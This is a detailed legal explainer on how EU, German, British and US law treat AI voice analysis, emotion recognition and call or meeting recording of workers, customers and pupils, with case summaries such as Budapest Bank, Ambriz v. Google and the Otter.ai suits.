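The article is a single sentence, so employers rely heavily on the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025. The Commission interprets "workplace" to include video calls, job applicants and volunteers. It also counts an "angry attitude" as an emotion, so a vendor can't avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. However, the guidelines are non-binding (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025), and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the article differently.

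According to the guidelines, the ban applies only to emotions inferred from biometric data, which software extracts from physical or behavioural characteristics such as facial expressions, typing rhythm and the sound of the voice. The ban does not cover sentiment analysis of written text. Software may also report that an agent raised her voice, which anyone could hear, but may not infer from it that she was angry.

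The ban therefore covers tone of voice, but an employer may still run sentiment analysis on an agent's words. Words were the better guide to people's feelings in the study by Koch and colleagues, but one argument for the distinction is that people can choose their words more easily than they can control their voices. An agent can also dispute a sentiment score more easily than a score for tone, because she can point to the words she used.

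Sentiment analysis of a transcript is probably legal, because a transcript keeps none of the sound of the speaker's voice. An agent could argue that the transcript still comes from her voice, and the Commission's example of text analysis is about the style of an article, not a transcript of speech. A product that combines the transcript with pitch or loudness to judge an agent's emotions would fall under the ban.

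The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, warns in *Red Lines under EU AI Act* that a court could read the Act's definition of biometric data more narrowly than its wording suggests. EU data protection law counts data as biometric only if it allows or confirms a person's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits that condition, but its introduction says the term should be interpreted in the light of data protection law. If a court added the condition, many emotion detectors that can't identify anyone would fall outside the ban. The Forum also finds it unclear whether the ban covers a meeting transcription tool that infers emotions only as a secondary function.

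### Agents and customers

A call centre may not use voice analysis to track its agents' anger, but the guidelines allow it to track customers' anger, for example to help agents cope with difficult calls. When both voices share one audio channel, the employer needs a reliable way to exclude the agent's voice.

The ban on inferring workers' emotions probably doesn't stop a company from scoring a call-centre agent on her customers' emotions. If the software detects customers' anger in 30 of her calls and her manager counts those calls against her, the company has inferred nothing about her own feelings. Data protection law would still require the employer to justify such a score.

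The Commission also allows emotion recognition for an employee's personal training, provided that the results are not shared with human resources and do not affect the working relationship. Article 5(1)(f) contains no such exception, so an employer would be relying on the Commission's interpretation. A private prompt that an agent sounds tense might qualify, but not if the same signal also fed a performance score.

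### Medical and safety uses

The medical and safety exception is narrow. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use emotion recognition to catch thieves. Employers also can't use it to monitor stress generally or to detect burnout or depression at work. An employer could measure anxiety in people who operate dangerous machines, but could not use the results to assess their work.

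Schools need this exception to use microphones that detect aggression. The guidelines' examples of emotion recognition include software that infers from a pupil's voice that he is furious and about to become violent. A school would have to show that the system was strictly necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work, which would be hard with a detector as unreliable as the one ProPublica tested. The school also couldn't reuse the data for other purposes, which seems to rule out keeping a record of which pupils sounded angry. The ban doesn't apply to detectors for gunshots or spoken calls for help, because they don't infer emotion.

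### How the rules apply to three systems

The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems intended to evaluate workers' performance or pupils' learning, as well as emotion recognition systems that the Act doesn't ban. The table shows how both sets of rules apply to a voice-tone meter, a transcript checklist and a lesson-analysis tool.

| System and use | Emotion ban | High-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
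| Tone meter that tells managers when agents sound angry | Banned | Not applicable |
| The same meter, seen only by the agent for training | Allowed under the guidelines | Yes |
| Checklist scoring of agents from transcripts | Outside the ban | Yes |
| Report on a lesson's talk time and questions, seen only by the teacher | Outside the ban | Arguably not |
| The same report, used in teachers' appraisals | Outside the ban | Yes |
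| Lesson report that infers pupils' interest from their voices | Banned | Not applicable |

An employer could accidentally move from the third row to the first. Suppose a checklist includes the question "Did the agent sound bored?" A model that processes only the transcript can answer only from the words. If the vendor replaces it with a model that processes the recording, answering the same question would mean inferring emotion from the voice, and the employer would break the ban even though the checklist hadn't changed.

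The lesson tool's classification depends partly on the use its developer intended. If a head teacher starts using private lesson reports for appraisals, the school has changed the tool's purpose and can take on the developer's legal duties under Article 25. The same could happen to a company that buys a meeting assistant to take notes and then uses it to rate staff.

### High-risk duties and the delay to December 2027

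Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data for bias, document how the systems work, keep logs, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. An employer must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using the system. Public schools must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. These duties would oblige vendors to test for some of the faults that agents can't find on their own, but they don't guarantee that the human checks will work.

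These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on this list. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). EU lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

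The delayed rules will apply to a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. A call centre could therefore keep its existing scoring software for years without meeting the new duties, though many products may soon lose this exemption because vendors often replace their language models. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The emotion ban applies to both old and new systems.

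The same regulation gives employers limited permission to handle sensitive data to detect and correct bias. This could help a company that needs to know its agents' ethnicity to test whether its software scores one group too low. However, the data must be strictly necessary, and a company could often test for accent bias with less sensitive information.

Since 2 August 2026, companies that use emotion recognition where the Act allows it, such as on customers' voices, have also had to tell the people exposed to it.

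### Has anyone enforced the ban?

National authorities have been able to enforce the emotion ban since 2 August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €70 million. *Red Lines* describes enforcement as highly fragmented.

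No authority appeared to have announced a fine under the emotion ban by early December 2026. Vendors may have switched off the banned features, or violations may have gone undetected. An agent who sees only a score for "empathy" can't tell whether it came from her words or her voice, and her manager may not know either, so an inspector would need the vendor's technical documents as well as the agent's complaint.

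### What data protection law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It treats recordings, transcripts and scores as personal data if the employer can link them to a person, so it covers much of what the emotion ban does not. The employer must have a legal basis for using this data, tell people what it does with it, and keep no more than it needs.

Consent is one legal basis, but it is valid only if people give it freely. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's privacy regulators, considers employees' consent problematic because they may fear the consequences of refusing. An agent who has to sign a consent form on her first day before she can start work hardly has a free choice. A teacher who can try, ignore or delete a lesson-analysis app has a freer one, provided that the head teacher doesn't keep a list of who declined.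 However, the teacher can't consent for the pupils whose voices are recorded.

Employers therefore usually rely on their legitimate interests. They must identify a real interest, show that the monitoring is necessary for it, and weigh that interest against those of the people they record. A company that wants to check whether agents read out a legal warning has a good case for searching calls for that warning, but a weaker one for scoring the rest of the conversation.

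If monitoring is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, the employer must carry out an impact assessment before it starts. Scoring all calls by named employees would normally require one. The assessment describes what the system does, whether it is necessary, what could go wrong, and how the employer will reduce the risks. If a high risk remains, the employer must consult the regulator.

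The GDPR also generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and national law. Dismissal by software would clearly count, and the loss of a large bonus probably would. The Court of Justice held in its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. That case was about loans, but a call score that managers almost always follow could be treated in the same way. This would weaken employers' common argument that a manager makes the final decision.

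Since 2 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write the EU's Platform Work Directive into national law, a stricter rule has applied to people who get work through digital platforms. Platforms may not use automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, or about private conversations. The rule isn't limited to biometric data, so it also covers emotions inferred from a transcript. Most call-centre employees don't work through a platform, so the rule doesn't protect them.

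### The Budapest Bank case

In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority, NAIH, fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints over software that analysed its customer service calls. NAIH (2023) called the fine a record. Press and legal reports put it at between €634,000 and about €700,000.

NAIH learned of the software during another investigation and opened a separate one in 2021. According to the authority's summary in the EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the bank recorded all customer service calls, and each night the software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated the customers' emotional state. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees chose people from the list and called them to find out what was wrong. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days.

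The investigation covered May 2018 to September 2021. Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) explains that the software also measured silences, interruptions, speed, volume and tone. The bank argued that the system stored no identifiable personal data. NAIH disagreed, because each call had a number that the bank could link to a customer, and staff could replay the recording.

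The bank admitted that it hadn't told customers about the AI analysis. It said an explanation would have made the introduction to each call too long. Its privacy notice mentioned quality assurance and complaint prevention but gave no real information about voice analysis, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*. Customers also had no way to object. NAIH treated the bank's attempt to keep dissatisfied customers as marketing, which people have an absolute right to refuse.

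The bank had completed the required paperwork. In its impact assessment, it concluded that the analysis was high-risk but included no effective measures to reduce the risk. CMS reports that the bank justified the analysis by its interests in keeping customers and working more efficiently, but did not separate the processing that each interest required or properly examine whether the processing was proportionate.

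The bank also used the results to rate the quality of employees' work. NAIH held that the bank needed a separate balancing test for employees, because their subordinate position made them vulnerable. The bank had not provided adequate safeguards for them.

DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* reports that NAIH also found the software poor at predicting customers' emotions and thought such analysis justifiable only in rare situations, such as some treatment of patients. NAIH ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions and to continue the rest only if it complied with the GDPR. It did not rule all AI analysis of calls unlawful, so another company could still search calls for keywords if it had a proper legal basis and told people about it.

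The case is a weaker guide to the law on automated decisions. Lewis Silkin reports that NAIH found automated decision-making because the ranking influenced employees, even though they chose whom to call. The firm considered this conclusion questionable. The published list of violations omits Article 22, which restricts automated decisions. The bank's failures to inform people, let them object and justify the processing were enough for the fine.

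If a bank introduced Budapest Bank's system today, the emotion ban would prohibit it from inferring employees' emotions from their voices to rate them, but would not stop it from analysing customers. For a large bank, the maximum fine for breaking the ban would be at least €35 million, more than 50 times what Budapest Bank paid.

### Works councils in Germany

The AI Act allows member states to keep or introduce laws that protect workers better, and the Commission says collective agreements may do the same. In Germany, section 87 of the Works Constitution Act requires an employer to get the works council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Employees can elect a council in workplaces with at least five permanent staff. The Federal Labour Court applies the requirement to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer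 intends. A meeting assistant that stores searchable transcripts under employees' names would normally need the council's agreement, even if the company wants it only for minutes.

If the two sides can't agree, the dispute goes to a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board's decision can replace an agreement. Until the board decides, the council can ask a court to stop the employer from using the system. Few council members could check how a vendor calculates a score, but the council can bring in an outside expert on AI, usually at the employer's expense.

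A council could use this power to insist on team results only, or on deletion after 30 days. But it cannot agree to monitoring that breaks the GDPR, as the Court of Justice confirmed in December 2024. The power also depends on who controls the technology. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT through their own private accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did in them. A council would have a stronger case if the employer bought company accounts with an administrator's dashboard.

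Many small companies have no works council. German criminal law still protects their employees, since anyone who records private speech without authority can face up to three years in prison. Public schools have staff councils with broadly similar rights under state law, but these represent teachers rather than pupils.

### Britain after the 2025 reforms

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since changed parts of it. A British employer may infer agents' emotions from their voices if it can justify this under data protection law, which may be difficult. In October 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, warned organisations against emotion analysis technologies. Stephen Bonner, then its deputy commissioner, said the technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever."

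The ICO's October 2023 guidance explains how the law applies to monitoring workers, including their calls and messages. Employers should tell workers what they collect and why, choose the least intrusive method that achieves their purpose, and consult staff or their representatives unless they have a good reason not to. The ICO considers it usually inappropriate to rely on workers' consent, because employers have more power than they do. It accepts secret monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as a suspected crime, and warns that people working at home expect more privacy. The guidance is not new law, but employers that ignore it will find it harder to defend their decisions.

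The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on automated decisions from February 2026. Suppose software cuts an agent's £200 bonus whenever her average score falls below 70, and the cut is serious enough to count as a significant decision. The old rule prohibited this unless an exception applied. Under the new rule, the employer can make the cut on most legal bases, but must tell the agent about the decision, let her comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

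These safeguards apply only when a decision has no meaningful human involvement. A company such as Co-op Legal Services, which says its tool makes no decisions, could therefore argue that the safeguards don't apply. It would be hard to call a manager's involvement meaningful if they approve 200 bonus cuts in five minutes, spending 1.5 seconds on each. The argument for meaningful involvement is much stronger if the manager listens to the disputed calls and can change the result.

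An agent can still ask for her recordings, transcripts and scores, though under the 2025 Act the employer need only make a reasonable and proportionate search. She could ask for the ten calls with her lowest scores and check them for transcription errors. Since June 2026, organisations have had to offer a way to complain about how they use personal data and to acknowledge complaints within 30 days.

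Equality law may help where data protection law is too general. If software consistently gives lower scores to agents with an accent associated with their national origin, the employer may have to justify using it under the Equality Act 2010. The employer may also have to make reasonable adjustments for a disabled employee, for example by ignoring pauses when scoring an agent who stammers. The agent would still need some evidence of the disadvantage.

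Proposed British reforms would give workers more influence before monitoring begins. In 2024 the government promised to consult on requiring employers to negotiate with unions or staff representatives before they introduce surveillance technology, but the Employment Rights Act 2025 did not include that requirement. The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, went further with a 2024 model bill that would ban harmful uses of emotion recognition at work and give workers a right to human review of important decisions. Neither proposal would let British staff block a monitoring system until the employer reaches an agreement or a conciliation board decides, as German works councils can.

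## What does United States law allow?

In most American states, a call centre may rate its agents' emotions from their voices. No federal law bans this, and the country has no general data protection law like the GDPR that would make the employer justify it. Sara Steffens, a labour advocate, told a House of Representatives subcommittee that no federal law even requires employers to notify staff about monitoring (*Testimony of Sara Steffens*). People who challenge speech monitoring therefore rely on older laws about wiretapping, unions and discrimination, and on state laws that differ widely.

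### Whose consent does a recording need?

The federal Wiretap Act forbids using a device to intercept phone calls or private conversations, but generally allows it if one participant consents. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) explains that this consent doesn't protect someone who records in order to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. About a dozen states, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, require everyone's consent for at least some private conversations.

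Employers also have a business-telephone exception. An employer that controls the phone system may monitor calls in the ordinary course of business but must stop once it is clear that a call is personal, according to *Who's Got the Power?* (Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), written for two groups that campaign for privacy and workers' rights. In a 1983 case the paper cites, *Watkins v. L.M. Berry*, a supervisor had listened to an employee telling a friend about a job interview elsewhere. The employee knew that the company monitored sales calls, but the appeals court held that this did not mean she had agreed to the monitoring of personal calls.

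A supervisor monitoring a call can stop listening when the conversation turns to a personal matter such as a job interview, but software that scores every call continues unless it is designed to stop. An employer is therefore safer with employees' written consent, which it can make a condition of the job.

| Where the software listens | Federal law | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's call to a call centre | Lawful if the agent has agreed | Customer must agree too, usually by staying on the line after a notice |
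| Headset at a drive-thru | Lawful if the worker has agreed | Probably lawful for orders, less clearly for asides to colleagues |
| Hidden microphone in a break room | Unlawful if the speakers reasonably expect privacy | Unlawful for confidential talk |

California's main rule on recording protects only confidential conversations, and a drive-thru customer who shouts an order into an outdoor speaker can hardly expect nobody else to hear it. A worker's remark to a colleague between cars is more likely to qualify. Both workers may have agreed to a headset that coaches them on customer service without agreeing to have everything else they say analyzed. Burger King's statement that its assistant isn't meant to record conversations wouldn't settle whether the system is legal, because the federal Act covers intercepting speech as well as storing it.

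The telephone exception doesn't cover a hidden microphone in a break room, because no phone is involved, and nobody there has consented to being recorded. The recording could be legal if the employer puts up a sign and everyone signs a consent form. Connecticut is stricter and prohibits monitoring in break rooms and restrooms, according to Steffens. California bans recording in restrooms, locker rooms and changing rooms, but its list doesn't include break rooms.

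### When is a vendor an eavesdropper?

Customers and people in meetings have brought most of the recent wiretap lawsuits, partly because call-center agents have usually consented. Many of the suits rely on the California Invasion of Privacy Act. Its section 631 forbids an outsider to learn the contents of a call in transit without everyone's consent. A company doesn't break this rule by listening to its own calls, so the dispute is over whether the vendor that transcribes and scores them counts as an outsider or as the company's equipment.

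*Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* (2025), a decision of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, traces the question to two older cases. In 1975 a California court found no violation when a man taped his own phone conversation. In 1985 the California Supreme Court held that a woman's friend could be liable for secretly listening, at the woman's request, to her call with her former husband. The friend was an "unannounced second auditor", regardless of what she intended to do with what she heard.

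American judges have drawn two tests from these cases. Under the extension test, a vendor that records and analyses calls only for its client is like the tape recorder. Under the capability test, a vendor becomes a third party if it can use the calls for its own purposes, such as training its models. If the heating company's vendor had a contract that let it train on calls, but had never done so, it would probably pass the first test and fail the second.

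Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's in Delano, California, and gave her name, address and card number to an automated voice that thanked her for calling Domino's. ConverseNow, the company behind the voice, said on its website that its system learned from millions of conversations a month. In August 2025, Judge Susan Illston adopted the capability test and refused to dismiss Taylor's lawsuit. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports that the ruling also let Taylor pursue a claim under section 632, which covers confidential conversations.

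Judge Illston's ruling, like most in this area, came before either side had presented evidence. At that stage the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so a company that loses such a ruling can still win the case.

### *Ambriz v. Google*

*Ambriz* is the best-known case about call centres. Google's Cloud Contact Center AI answers customers with a virtual agent and allegedly keeps recording and analysing the call after a human takes over, in order to assist that person. A judge dismissed the first complaint in June 2024, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Dismisses Complaint Accusing Google of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls* (2024), but an amended complaint survived in February 2025. Google had argued that it didn't train on the calls unless its business customers agreed, but the court held that its alleged ability to train on them was enough, according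 to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025).

The argument has since moved to consent. MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026) reports that Google asked for dismissal again in June 2026, saying that Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon had told callers that outside service providers would record and assist with their calls. The plaintiffs answered that Google couldn't rely on other companies' policies to establish consent, according to their brief in MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026). Google filed its reply on 10 September, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026), and the case was still at the pleading stage three years after it began.

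Google's argument is stronger where callers hear the disclosure before they speak. Someone phoning about a late delivery is much less likely to have seen a disclosure in an online privacy policy. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, filed in July 2026, a customer of the restaurant chain Chipotle did hear that her call "will be recorded". She argues that the message didn't disclose that an AI company would receive the call and use it for its own purposes.

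### Different results for similar software

A claim over much the same product can fail under federal law but proceed under California law. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) compares two rulings. In November 2025 a California federal court let a claim proceed against Invoca, whose software searches calls for phrases and detects sentiment. In January 2026 an Illinois federal court dismissed a claim against RingCentral, whose phone service transcribed and summarised calls to dental clinics and rated their sentiment. The plaintiff had sued only under the federal Act, which exempts communications providers acting in the ordinary course of business. The judge found that AI analysis was essential to what RingCentral sold, an "AI-powered business communications platform".

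Under that reasoning, a phone company that adds a little AI analysis as an extra might, oddly, have a weaker defence than one that builds its whole service around it. The court allowed the plaintiff to try again after the dismissal, and other courts may not follow its reasoning.

Plaintiffs prefer California law because it allows $5,000 per violation without proof of financial loss. If an agent takes 800 calls a month, all from Californians who haven't consented, the company could in theory owe $4 million for that month. Facing damages of that size, a company may settle even if it thinks it would win at trial.

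Companies have had some successes too. Federal courts hear claims only from people who have suffered a concrete injury, and *Recording of Customer Service Call Not Private or Personal Enough* (Verdin, 2025) reports a case that failed for lack of one. In *Thele v. Google*, about AI features in Gmail, Chat and Meet, the judge dismissed the complaint in July 2026 because the plaintiffs hadn't identified any personal information that the AI had actually accessed. The plaintiffs have since amended the complaint.

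Papa John's and its call-centre contractor Cognizant won their privacy case outright in mid-2026, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Novel Privacy Ruling Could Narrow Scope of 'Wiretapping' Statute* (2026). Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) advises other defendants to check early whether their call centres have any traditional landlines or mobile phones, because the California statute may not cover other equipment. If more judges accept this argument, a caller's privacy could depend on whether the agent uses a phone or a laptop.

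### Meeting assistants in court

The leading case about meeting assistants combines several suits against Otter.ai, which makes one of these assistants. Otter argued that it acts only for the account holder who switches the assistant on. Judge Eumi Lee rejected that argument for now in August 2026. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs plausibly alleged Otter kept conversations and used them to develop its own models, which could make the company a third-party eavesdropper.

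MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' main federal, California and Illinois claims against Otter.ai can continue. The judge dismissed the computer-hacking claims but let the plaintiffs amend them. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that several plaintiffs also failed to show that they could reasonably expect privacy. Many employees could have the same problem, because an expectation of privacy is probably harder to show for a weekly meeting that 15 people attend and someone always minutes than for a private talk with a colleague about an illness.

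Granola, another assistant, captures sound from the user's own computer, so no bot appears on the list of participants. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) reports that Granola's website said "Other people in the room won't know it's there". Chamberlain, a Florida resident who never used Granola, sued in July 2026, alleging that someone else had used it in a meeting Chamberlain attended. Granola offers notices such as a chat message, but according to the complaint, users have to switch them on.

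Under the federal Act, Granola can argue that its user consented to the recording. The plaintiff replies that this consent is no defense because the recording was made to further a crime or civil wrong, including a breach of California's wiretap law. That exception requires a wrong independent of the recording itself, so the plaintiff's argument looks weak if the company only recorded people secretly, and stronger if it then misused what they said. The case was at an early stage in October 2026, when Bleicher and Landis described it.

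### Voiceprints in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires private companies to give written notice and get a written release before they collect a voiceprint, a set of measurements that can identify someone by voice. People can sue for $1,000 for a careless violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. This right to sue has made the Act far more effective than laws that only officials can enforce.

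An ordinary recording isn't a voiceprint, but separating the speakers in it may create something close to one. If software labels two voices "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" and keeps nothing that could be used to recognise them later, the company using it has a good argument that it identified nobody. That argument is much weaker if the software recognises the same person in next week's meeting. In June 2026 a judge let a voiceprint claim against Meta continue because the two sides still disputed whether Meta had obtained recordings in a way that could identify the plaintiff, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*.

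The Illinois claim against Otter survived the August ruling. Otter's competitor Fireflies.ai faces similar suits. Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* described those suits shortly before the Otter ruling and noted that no court had decided any of these meeting-assistant cases on the merits.

BIPA could also affect emotion recognition. Frerick and colleagues cite two rulings that treated data from images as biometric where the software also drew conclusions about people, such as their emotions. A tone meter that never identifies the speaker would be a harder case, and lawyers disagree about the scope of the European ban for much the same reason. The Illinois law doesn't apply to government bodies, so public schools are exempt. Many unionised workers have to take their claims to arbitration.

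### Talk about pay and unions

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Two cooks who compare wages over their headsets have this protection. The Act doesn't cover supervisors, farm workers, domestic workers or independent contractors. It also doesn't cover public school teachers, whose protection depends on state law.

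Under the National Labor Relations Act, employers may not spy on protected activity, such as union organising, or give the impression that they are doing so. But the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, generally lets an employer keep using open monitoring introduced before workers began to organise. A restaurant that already scores headset conversations for courtesy could therefore continue during a union campaign, but it would probably break the law if a manager started searching the transcripts for "union" or "pay rise". Frerick and colleagues point out that the Board's approach encourages employers to install monitoring before workers organise.

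Steffens quotes a school bus driver whose bus had cameras to protect the children. The driver said managers also used them to listen to staff and as evidence in personnel matters. This account shows how a safety device can let an employer hear conversations that nobody expected the employer to hear, though it doesn't establish that anyone was organising.

A worker who loses hours or a job after such a conversation must show that the conversation was protected, that the employer knew about it, and that the employer punished the worker partly out of hostility to it. The employer can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway. A year of scored calls makes that easier to prove. The worker may also never learn that a manager searched the transcripts.

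In an October 2022 memo, the labour board's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, proposed a rule to deal with this secrecy. The board would presume that monitoring was unlawful if it interfered with workers' rights to organise, and the employer would have to show a legitimate need that it couldn't meet less intrusively. The memo never became binding law, because a general counsel brings cases to the board but can't make its rules alone. Her office's new leadership withdrew the memo in February 2025, after President Trump took office. The withdrawal ended the effort to extend the Act and the older rulings but left both in place.

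Enforcement is also slow and mild. Steffens puts the labour board's backlog at more than 15,000 cases, and notes that an employer that spies illegally may only have to post a notice admitting it. A worker who proves they were illegally dismissed can get their job and lost pay back, but it may take years.

### When an accent or a disability lowers the score

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race or national origin. The Act doesn't mention accent, but courts treat it as closely tied to national origin. An employer may generally count an accent against someone only if it materially interferes with the job. A low score from a speech recogniser is poor evidence of interference, since customers may have understood every word.

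An agent doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. Under the disparate impact doctrine, a neutral rule can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group and the employer can't justify it. Suppose software scores decide a bonus, and 60 of 100 agents with general American accents receive it, compared with 40 of 100 with Indian accents. The second group's rate is 67% (40/60) of the first group's. Regulators have long treated a ratio below 80% as a rough warning sign, so these results would call for an explanation.

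In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has since largely stopped pursuing them. Workers can still sue, but they need scores for the whole workforce, which the employer holds. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the use of AI in employment decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect. In civil rights regulations in force since October 2025, California warns that systems that judge tone of voice may discriminate by race, national origin or disability.

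The Americans with Disabilities Act gives an agent who stammers a more direct remedy. She can ask her employer not to count her pauses as dead air, and the employer must agree to a reasonable adjustment unless it would cause undue hardship. Switching off one line on a scoring form is unlikely to cause such hardship. However, she has to know that the software counts pauses, and she may have to disclose her disability to get the change.

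In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint that applies some of these ideas to promotion rather than call scoring. A deaf Indigenous woman at the software company Intuit said that an automated video interview had disadvantaged her and that the feedback advised her to practise "active listening". HireVue, which supplied the interview system, denied that Intuit had used an AI assessment. The dispute shows how hard it can be for an applicant to find out what software judged her.

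### State monitoring laws and bills

Most state monitoring laws require notice and leave the employer free to choose what it monitors.

| Law or bill | Main effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York notice law | Written notice on hiring, which the employee must acknowledge, and a posted notice | In force since 2022 |
| Connecticut and Delaware notice laws | Written notice before monitoring | In force |
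| California Consumer Privacy Act | Staff can see and correct their data; employers may collect only what is reasonably necessary | Covers employees since 2023 |
| Maine L.D. 61 | Notice before surveillance; limits on audiovisual monitoring in homes and private cars | Passed |
| Colorado S.B. 26-189 | Notice, correction and human review of important automated decisions | Takes effect in 2027 |
| Connecticut S.B. 5 | Notice of automated employment decisions | Passed in 2026 |
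| California S.B. 7 | Human review of automated discipline and dismissal | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| California A.B. 1221 and A.B. 1331 | Limits on emotion recognition and on monitoring in break rooms | Did not pass in 2025 |
| California S.B. 947 | Revised version of S.B. 7 | Introduced in 2026 |
| Stop Spying Bosses Act and No Robot Bosses Act | Federal limits on monitoring and automated decisions | Not passed by July 2026 |

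New York's law covers phone calls, email and internet use, so it applies more clearly to a call centre than to a microphone on a restaurant ceiling. A call centre must tell a new agent when she starts that it may monitor her calls, but it doesn't have to tell her that software rates her empathy or that the rating affects her bonus.

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets an agent at a company large enough to be covered request the data the company holds about her, or authorise her union to request it. If 50 agents authorised their union, it could check the data for signs that agents are penalised for their accents. The Act also limits what data employers can collect, but workers can't sue employers who break that limit. Frerick and colleagues criticise the exceptions in California's rules on automated decisions.

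S.B. 7 would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom objected that its notice requirements would burden businesses even when their tools were harmless. The two surveillance bills would have come closer to the European approach, because one of them, A.B. 1221, would have banned emotion recognition at work.

### Recording in schools

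Federal wiretap law applies in schools too. A teacher who records her own lesson is a participant, so her consent is generally enough under the federal Act. A microphone in the ceiling of a school toilet can pick up conversations in which nobody has consented. A sensor that measures only loudness probably doesn't intercept a conversation, because it doesn't capture what anyone says. A sensor that detects chosen words comes closer to interception, even if it stores nothing.

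State rules on recording in classrooms vary. California forbids anyone, including a pupil, to use a recording device in a classroom without the consent of the teacher and the principal. Texas requires a parent's written consent before school staff record a child's voice, but exempts recordings made for ordinary classroom instruction or for safety in common areas. It also requires schools to install cameras with sound in some special education classrooms if a parent asks, because pupils there may be unable to report abuse.

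The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) gives parents access to their child's education records and restricts whom the school may show them to. It doesn't govern whether a school may make a record. A recording of a whole-class discussion may not count as any one pupil's record, but a transcript that the school puts in a pupil's disciplinary file would. A school can share records with a vendor that works for it under its control. Parents can complain to the Department of Education but can't sue under FERPA.

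The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act applies to companies that collect personal information online from children under 13, including recordings of their voices. These companies normally need a parent's consent, though the Federal Trade Commission has long let schools give it for purely educational uses. Training a vendor's general speech recogniser on students' voices would probably not count as an educational use. The commission's 2025 amendments added voiceprints to the protected information and barred companies from keeping children's data indefinitely.

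Public schools must also obey the Constitution, which doesn't bind private ones. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court held in *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985) that a school search must be justified at the start and no more intrusive than necessary. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled against a Tennessee school that had put video cameras in changing rooms. A microphone that transmitted pupils' conversations from a toilet would face similar objections, while a noise alarm would be easier to defend. Teachers have less protection in class. A federal court in Illinois held in 2007 that they had no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they said there.

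The First Amendment limits punishment for speech more clearly than it limits listening to speech. Under *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969), a public school generally can't punish pupils for expressing opinions unless it reasonably expects substantial disruption or a violation of others' rights. But in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), about army surveillance of civilians, the Supreme Court held that people couldn't sue merely because the surveillance existed and had chilled their speech. A pupil who stops arguing in class because of the microphones would therefore have a much harder case than a pupil suspended for something the microphones recorded.

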